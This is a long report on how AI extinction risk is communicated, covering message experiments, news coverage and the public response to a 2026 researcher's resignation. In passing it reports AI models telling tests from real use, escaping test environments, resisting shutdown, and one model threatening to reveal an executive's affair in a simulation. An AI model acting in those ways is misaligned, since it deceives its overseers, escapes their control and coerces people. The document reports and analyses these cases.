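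"Safety" sounds simpler but causes more trouble, because people already associate it with seat belts and children's websites. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought companies already had AI under complete control because chatbots refuse to produce illegal or sexual content. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but a newcomer may think of a chess computer, which can beat anyone but is harmless, or of a conscious mind that resents people. "P(doom)", the insiders' term for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, is no more exact. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

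Experts say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents invented facts as true, but many people misunderstand the word. *How do people think AI works?* analyses a survey in which 51% of respondents knew this meaning, 21% thought the word meant that the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares "alignment", "safety" or "superintelligence" with plainer words. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing language that describes AI as if it were human. Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about AI in one of two versions. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody fully understands "the mechanisms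 behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as loss of control, jobs and safety testing. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

A further 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophe. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the first view had changed as if it had not, and about 37 times as likely for the second. The result on loss of control was inconclusive. For these readers at least, the content of an article mattered more than its style. But Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so they could not have detected the main harm that jargon might do, which is to leave readers unable to follow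 the argument.

### Science fiction

Films give people a picture of loss of control, but often the wrong one. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder*, a 2022 blog post, says that the average person hears a warning about AI either as a prediction of job losses or as a film in which robots set cities on fire. Trippenbach and colleagues add that stories with charismatic heroes and killer robots lead audiences to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. One of the experts who answered Field said the main misconception about catastrophic risk is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in "many movies".

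Yet few members of the public give this as a reason for disagreeing. Only about ten of Rethink Priorities' 342 objectors mentioned science fiction, and only two mentioned AI's lack of a body. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about 30% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Communicators may now find it harder to persuade people that something so familiar could be dangerous than that it is real.

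Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* also convey one part of the argument very well, that machines could turn on the people who built them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers this idea essential because it weakens the case for racing to build such a machine. But he worries that it sounds like science fiction, and wants communicators to explain step by step how a trained system could end up with dangerous aims. Otherwise listeners may think the speaker is just imagining the machine as a person.

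### How well AI experts know the argument

People with technical training may still be unfamiliar with the safety argument. Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, how well they knew several of its concepts. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to sell shoes would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could succeed if somebody switched it off. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the concept or knew only its name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For the alignment problem itself, 33% had never heard of it or knew only its name.

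Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

That explanation may be wrong, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. About 9% of the sample also worked on AI safety full-time or as researchers. Both facts would produce a link even if reading persuaded nobody. The link was also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most had little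 or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means.

Field also had the experts read a short passage, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article. None of the passages clearly changed their views. At the Harvard talk, too, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk, and two lowered it. Both groups were small, but neither result suggests that hearing the argument once would change sceptical experts' minds.

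### Whether a short message can carry the argument

Karnofsky argued in early 2023 that people can repeat a simplified warning without understanding it, and that this can do harm. He imagines someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend accepts only the first point, because it is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right country or company build AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen several times, though he gives no examples. He worries most about it happening among people in and around governments.

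He also fears that people who know only that AI is dangerous will relax too early. Suppose a few alarming incidents cause widespread concern, developers train their systems to behave better, and the incidents become rarer. The public concludes that the problem is solved, but the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only where nobody will notice. Karnofsky noted that AI systems at the time didn't really do this. But Bengio and colleagues found that models now often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the worry less hypothetical.

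He therefore wants communicators to aim for listeners who could defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, and to favor repeated conversations with people they know over messages that spread widely online. The Harvard talk gives this some support. After about an hour of explanation, counterarguments and questions, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and the biggest average increase, 12 percentage points, was among people who had heard only a little before.

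However, Kestin and Soares measured agreement and did not test whether anyone could explain the argument. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and Karnofsky would want to know whether that confidence was justified. No comparison group heard a two-minute version, which might have worked just as well.

Long explanations also reach few people. About 180 people attended the talk, and reaching 1% of American adults would take more than 14,000 talks of that size. Jacob Coxon's resignation warning spread far more widely within days. Most voters will only see the argument in a headline or a short video, so in practice the alternative to a short message is often no message at all.

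Karnofsky's example suggests that a short message about the power of AI should also warn that AI could harm whoever builds it. His imaginary friend went wrong by hearing about the power without the warning, which fits into a sentence. The reasons a good test result can mislead take longer to explain, and people who have never heard them may take a year without incidents as proof that AI is safe.

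## How news organisations choose and present AI risk stories

Editors have far more possible stories than they have space for, so their choices partly determine what most voters learn about loss of control over AI. In 1965, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge tried to work out what guides such choices by examining how four Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus.

### How a subject becomes news

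To get a story approved, a reporter usually has to persuade an editor that something has happened. Galtung and Ruge argued that a daily newspaper favours events that fit into a day. For example, newspapers report the opening of a dam but not the years of construction before it.

Editors also want a named person, preferably a powerful or famous one, whom readers can follow and reporters can interview. A conflict is better still, because each side supplies quotations and may soon do something else newsworthy. The story also needs something to show, such as a photograph, a video or a leaked document. When Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list of news values in 2017, they added conflict, audio-visual material and the likelihood that people would share a story online. All these researchers studied stories that newspapers had published, so they had to infer why editors rejected the others.

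A slow research problem lacks nearly all the qualities editors look for in a story. One example is the finding that AI models often distinguish a test from real use. Nobody can say when it became true, it has no obvious victim, and a photograph of it would show text on a screen. It will still be true next week, so an editor short of space can keep postponing the story.

Researchers can get round this by creating an event. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had a release date, famous signatories and a single sentence that fitted into a news report. A resignation works even better because it happens on a particular day and involves a conflict between a person and an employer. But the reporter then has to explain why the person left, which can leave less space for how an AI system could escape control. Resignations also become less surprising with repetition. *‘Gambling with our lives’*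 (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman), a CNN story about Jacob Coxon, called him "another AI employee" and pointed out that such warnings were not new.

### What coverage does to the public's priorities

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether the press influences what people consider important. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with how much emphasis local and national news outlets gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for the major items. They called this the agenda-setting function of the media.

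A correlation can't show that the press influenced voters, because both may have been reacting to the same events. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder therefore ran an experiment, published in 1982, in which people watched edited television news over a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defences came to rank defence higher among the country's problems, while viewers who didn't see the extra stories did not.

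According to agenda-setting theory, the salience of AI, or how important the public considers it, depends on how much coverage it gets compared with issues such as war or food prices, and for how long. Newspapers can therefore make AI a bigger issue without convincing anyone that it is dangerous. A single memorable article could also convince every reader of the danger without changing their priorities.

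The economist Anthony Downs thought public attention to a problem rarely lasts long. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a problem alarms some specialists, but the public takes little notice. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. In the third stage people learn what a solution would cost, and that those who benefit from the present arrangement would bear some of the cost. Interest fades in the fourth stage as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue enters the second stage. In the fifth, the problem enters a long period in which it gets only occasional attention.

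According to Downs, this happens to problems that most people don't suffer from, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Loss of control fits the first two conditions well. Nobody has suffered it yet, and hundreds of millions of people use the products of the companies that might cause it. It fits the third less well, because few subjects are as dramatic as extinction. But a warning loses some of its drama when there is nothing new to report the next day.

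Downs argued from examples and did not measure attention, and many issues have returned to the news repeatedly. But he noted that in the last stage, agencies and programmes founded during the enthusiasm usually outlive it, and the problem keeps more attention than it had before. A brief burst of coverage of AI risk could therefore matter a good deal if somebody passes a law or sets up an institute while it lasts.

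### What researchers have counted

Before chatbots became popular, most news about AI was business news. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues likewise found that business and technology were the dominant topics in AI coverage by five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018, and that articles discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks.

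Igor Ryazanov and colleagues analysed 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the twelve months around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found ten times as much coverage of AI in the second six months as in the first. The later articles also connected AI more closely with danger and featured experts and political leaders more often.

Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's account of those years, complains that the public was "bombarded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023 and that the excess produced a backlash a year later. The counts don't show whether that is fair, because an article can associate AI with danger by discussing faked images or lost jobs without mentioning extinction. Even counts of extinction stories depend on the method. If an article has twenty paragraphs about a new chatbot and a final one about a researcher who fears human extinction,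 a study that records each article's main subject will classify it as business, while a search for the word "extinction" will find it. A critic and a campaigner could each find support for their view in the same newspapers by using different methods.

All three studies also end before the summer of 2023. They provide a baseline for comparison with the press at the time of Coxon's warning in 2026, but are of little use for judging how it had changed by then.

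### A safety question told as a company drama

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They ran a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity and not to investors, so the dispute raised the serious AI safety question of whether such a board could restrain a company building a potentially dangerous technology.

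The next five days made a strong news story. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board gave in, and Altman returned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that much of the public saw this as an internal corporate story with no wider meaning.

Reporters had some excuse, since the directors gave no safety reason in public for dismissing Altman, and that week a journalist could check who was in charge far more easily than whether the company's safety processes worked. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the safety processes.

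### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, California time, Coxon posted seven messages on X. He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said senior people who chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press expressed fear in private.

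Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied the same evening that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon had arranged coverage with at least one newspaper in advance. Sceptics cited in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) say that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts specialising in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers such arrangements normal. He suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the message, but believes nobody involved knew how far it would spread.

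Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) was a story that many newspapers could reprint. It gave Coxon's main claims and said that models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer. It quoted Senator Bernie Sanders and the UN's human rights chief but no independent AI researcher. It also reported that two current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon, but did not name them or give Hubinger's figure. Readers would have learned that insiders were frightened, but little about why training makes a system's aims hard to check.

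According to the same story, the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure was the number of views, and one person can view a thread several times, so the number of people must have been smaller.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered more of the substance. It set out several routes to catastrophe, from engineered diseases to AI systems that resist shutdown. It also explained that a lab researcher who gives a 10% risk may mean little more than that they are very uncertain about something unprecedented, while outsiders hear the figure as they would if a Boeing safety chief gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

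### What the coverage left out

Much of the later reporting was about Coxon himself. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* followed his interviews, and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* identified the San Francisco park bench he had posted from. Stanciuc thought short summaries left out Coxon's argument. Coxon accepted that the companies' safety work was genuine, but argued that it could not withstand the pressure of competition and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

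His proposal was also overlooked. The sixth of his seven messages suggested that the remedy might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, yet Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, objected that he had failed to explain what anyone should do. The ban was a concrete demand, although it was for governments to carry out and gave Forlini's readers no instructions.

Many accounts also repeated "three years at OpenAI and Anthropic" without saying how long Coxon had spent at each. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he had been at Anthropic for roughly four months, and paddo cites a report that he joined only in July. Because he had joined the company so recently, the agreement of longer-serving colleagues is more important as evidence.

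The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more hostile complaint in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says the press presented Coxon as a programmer frightened by his own work, when Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he entered the industry. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much of AI safety. Goertzel points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a scholarship of about $20,000 the next year from a foundation close to the movement. He concedes that the exact sum comes from online gossip, because the records no longer seem to be public.

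If Goertzel is right that Hubinger feared AI before he joined a laboratory, news stories should have told readers, because his fear would then be weaker evidence that seeing the laboratory's work makes people afraid. His earlier fear has no bearing on whether he reported his own opinion truthfully.

### How Anthropic and the White House responded

Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press. It later told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to paddo. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean stopping training.

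Donald Trump was more cautious about AI in the summer than in September. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July, he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", though he did not want to fall behind China (Mitchell (2026), *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). On 11 September he said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin (2026), *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Three days later he called the risk a hoax in a rapid series of social media posts and asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed a report that officials in his administration were quietly split over whether to rein the technology in.

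Politics gave the press the conflict that a research problem lacks. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) describes three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backing the same bill. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, presents Trump as heading for "war with industry leaders and Congress".

### Why this warning spread and others did not

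Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings of the same kind, most of them from more senior people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. View counts exist for some of these episodes and for a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer about AI and office jobs, a useful comparison that did not involve a resignation. Kahn (2026) describes the post in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*.

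| Writer and date | Subject | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Leaving OpenAI; products put before safety | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Leaving Anthropic; "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer, February 2026 | AI taking over office work | Over 55 million in 24 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Leaving Anthropic; AI could kill everyone | 169 million in five days |

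Being an insider can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too. Personal sacrifice is not a much better explanation. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first shares, and reporters liked that detail, which may have made him more believable. But Shumer gave up nothing and still reached 55 million views in a day.

According to paddo, the story spread because others in the industry publicly confirmed the warning. Employers had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time Hubinger and others at Anthropic agreed in public, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. The explanation is plausible, but hard to test, because Hubinger replied the same evening and nobody can tell how far the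 thread would have spread without the replies. The July letter also casts some doubt on it. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic co-founders signed that letter soon after two models had reportedly escaped, yet it drew far less attention. However, the letter asked for "deliberately pacing" development, which is much less striking than a colleague's estimate that everyone may die.

Lambert puts more weight on timing. He argues that earlier warnings came before people were receptive to them, and that OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs and the attack on Hugging Face changed that. Lichtenberg adds growing anger about data centres as a factor. Polls first showed majority opposition to data centres in February and March 2026, just when Sharma resigned, and by September the subject was familiar to people who had never thought about alignment. Timing could explain why Sharma and Coxon, two Anthropic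 employees with similar messages seven months apart, received different amounts of attention. Too much else changed in those months to say which event mattered.

Luck probably helped Coxon's warning reach 169 million views. Lichtenberg describes cascades, in which people accept or repeat a claim because they see others doing so, whether or not it is true. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs and put many of them in eight separate groups, each of which saw only its own download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but any other result was possible. By analogy, a warning may need an insider, a frightening claim and a nervous public to have a chance of spreading as far as Coxon's, and even warnings with all three may usually fail.

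### How long the attention lasted

The thread passed 150 million views within about two days and had 169 million on the morning of 13 September. It gained about 75 million views a day over the first two days and fewer than 10 million a day after that.

The subject stayed in the news longer than the post did because new events followed. Amodei's essay, Trump's posts and two resignations from Google DeepMind came within ten days, and on 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. These stories were all about what prominent people had said or done. Someone who followed the news that month could have learned a lot about who agreed with Coxon without reading about the misplaced coin experiment or any similar experiment.

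A month after the resignation, the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) said that belief in the risk had risen and "nothing happened". Its main evidence is a London protest that drew about 300 people, but the protest was in February, so it cannot show how people reacted in September. A better sign that attention was fading or shallow is that AI was still not among voters' leading issues at the November midterms. In Downs's terms, September looks like the stage of alarmed discovery. If the bill passed, it would be the kind of law that remains after the public loses interest.

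### Who pays for AI journalism

Many newsrooms can't afford a reporter who spends months learning how AI systems work, and charitable donors have begun to pay for some of these reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, trains journalists and supports them while they work at established outlets, which have included *TIME* and NBC News. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds a large part of AI safety research.

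Critics see a conflict of interest when people who believe that AI may cause a catastrophe pay the journalists who cover AI. Donors can influence coverage without asking for particular stories, since paying for ten reporters on AI and none on water pollution changes what the public reads about. Donors can also become the subject of news stories. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange collapsed in November 2022, had given money to several news organisations, and *Vox* had to suspend a reporting project that his family's foundation was funding.

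Defenders of donor-funded journalism usually reply that the newsroom, not the donor, assigns and edits the stories. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright examined this arrangement in 2019 through 74 interviews with people from foundations, the non-profit news organisations they supported, and intermediaries. They found that foundations did not try to dictate content, but that the funding pushed journalists towards longer stories on a few broad themes and gave them extra work that had little to do with reporting. On that evidence, the critics are right that funding influences the choice of subjects, even though newsrooms control individual articles.

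AI companies also pay news organisations. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axios and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, and all three covered Coxon's attack on OpenAI. In several of these deals OpenAI pays to use articles, so they are commercial contracts rather than gifts, but an editor could worry about losing either. Disclosure helps readers judge a particular article, but it doesn't show which subjects a newsroom would have covered if its funding had been different.

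## What experiments show about different ways of describing the risk

A journalist or campaigner with only one paragraph to write about AI has to decide which risk to put first, such as lost jobs, a chatbot's effect on children or human extinction. Researchers call the aspect a message puts first its frame, and they compare frames in two ways. In a survey experiment, they give randomly chosen groups different texts, so any large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts. In a message test, they examine how an audience reacts to several possible wordings, with or without random groups.

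Warnings of catastrophe usually raise people's estimate of the danger, though often only a little. But Americans who compared messages said warnings about jobs and children were more likely to make them act. Researchers have nearly always measured these effects within minutes of showing people a message, so nobody knows which message would change how people vote.

### How far a warning moves people's beliefs

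*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports some of the smallest changes. The survey ran in four rounds, with about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. One argument, set out step by step in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems capable enough to control the future.

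In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%. Much of the movement was probably noise, since it's hard to pick the same number twice on a slider.

AI Impacts included a dummy argument that presented AI's possible contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. It did poorly at raising participants' risk estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People's ratings of how persuasive an argument is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them, which is a problem for any message test that relies on such ratings.

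Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking of individual arguments is unreliable. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction. A commenter on the results suggested that this pulled people with higher estimates down towards 5%, which is plausible because the average participant's estimate was 24%.

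Estimates shifted more among the audience at the March 2026 Harvard talk, though the 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. Kestin and Soares had people choose between seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. No comparison group heard a different talk, so some of the rise may have come from people wanting to agree with the speaker.

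Counterarguments may explain part of the difference between these results. In AI Impacts' first round, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the objections, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Kestin put them to Soares, who could answer, while AI Impacts' readers saw no replies. The two audiences were so different that this comparison proves little, but it suggests that experiments with one-sided texts overstate the effect a warning would have in a public debate, where somebody usually objects.

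Longer reading material can change some views in one sitting. In the "Doomsday" condition of a study by Hou and colleagues, 97 Americans without a computing background read excerpts from three published texts: an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees. In one simulation, Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not appear to change.

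Hou and colleagues designed this condition to check that their method could detect a change. They compared the readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing also changed after the reading, which may explain some of the shift in those answers. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is easier to trust.

Other tests also found modest changes. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an early test on the blog Slate Star Codex, readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale after they read a persuasive essay. Field divided 111 AI experts between four passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future, and their views barely changed. Fewer than 30 experts read each passage, so only a large effect would have shown up.

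Noah Wilson reported a much more dramatic result from a small pilot, in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after spending about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. The 79% could also include people whose concern rose by only half a point on a ten-point scale.

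### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics accept that warnings of extinction can raise concern, but argue that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked images. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

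*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's existential dangers, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

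Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be, depending on the experiment. The headlines about existential danger raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall.

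One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans, people who had read about existential danger rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual threshold for significance, about three would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. It did not recur in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, where the difference was a negligible 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

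The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers care less about biased software. They are also consistent with the poll results that show little sign of a fixed limit on how much people worry. However, participants rated each harm separately and could raise one rating without lowering another. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when people have to choose between the two issues, as a legislative committee with time for only one more hearing would.

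Many critics are mainly worried about choices of this second kind, or about who benefits from talk of existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects several versions of this complaint. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies use such talk to present themselves as responsible and so escape pressure over the harm they do now. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, sees it as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Both could be right even if reading about existential risk doesn't make anyone less concerned about present harms.

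*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which ratings of headlines cannot establish. To test whether institutions are distracted, researchers would have to count grants, hearings and enforcement actions before and after a burst of publicity about extinction.

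### Which subjects people say would make them act

Messages that raise people's estimate of a danger don't necessarily lead them to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four random messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times.

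This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message the highest rating. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst, and it scores zero if they pick it as the best and the worst equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored very well, with similar results for each. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

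These scores only show how the messages compare with each other. A respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, but found the extinction ones slightly less moving, would rank those last even though each would have persuaded her to sign. Another respondent might ignore all 18 and still have to name a favourite every time. The test had no group that read nothing, and it did not record whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to anybody, so it can't show that the message about jobs moved people at all.

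Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message on mental health, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. Better-written messages might or might not have raised the score for existential risk too. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

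Jobs may be a weaker theme than their first place suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who takes a warning about AI seriously might therefore sign up for a course without ever contacting a legislator.

Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This suggests that harms outside everyday life, such as a biological or nuclear attack, can also move people. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to current worries about global security. People may also find a catastrophe more compelling when they can picture how it would happen, but the test didn't vary that separately.

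A survey experiment from May 2024 gives a better idea of how much effect a message about ordinary harms can have. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave Americans one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects negatively, warning, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The sample of 3,165 people matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race.

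On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, twice as much as the positive article raised them. It also made people less willing to support further AI development. But it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on their expectations. That may be because many people already favoured regulation, or because people can dislike where a technology is heading without thinking the government would handle it better.

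Palm and her colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so this rule removed nobody from it. The experiment therefore compared fairly attentive readers with a wider mix of people, which could bias the results. Each article also combined several subjects, so the experiment can't show whether jobs, schools or surveillance caused the effect.

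Very short messages seem to have less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared a sentence about social progress with a "Pandora's box" sentence, which warned of many dangers and the possible end of humanity. Palm and her colleagues give the results as 59% support for developing AI after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference on their own.

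### From present problems to future ones

A communicator does not have to choose a single frame and can lead an audience from one to another. The research firm behind Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tried this in July and August 2026 with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which gives the researchers a running record of what they like. The successful script went through four stages:

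1. **Present problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. **Emerging problems:** a real case of an AI system that got out of its developer's control.
3. **Future problems:** people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself.
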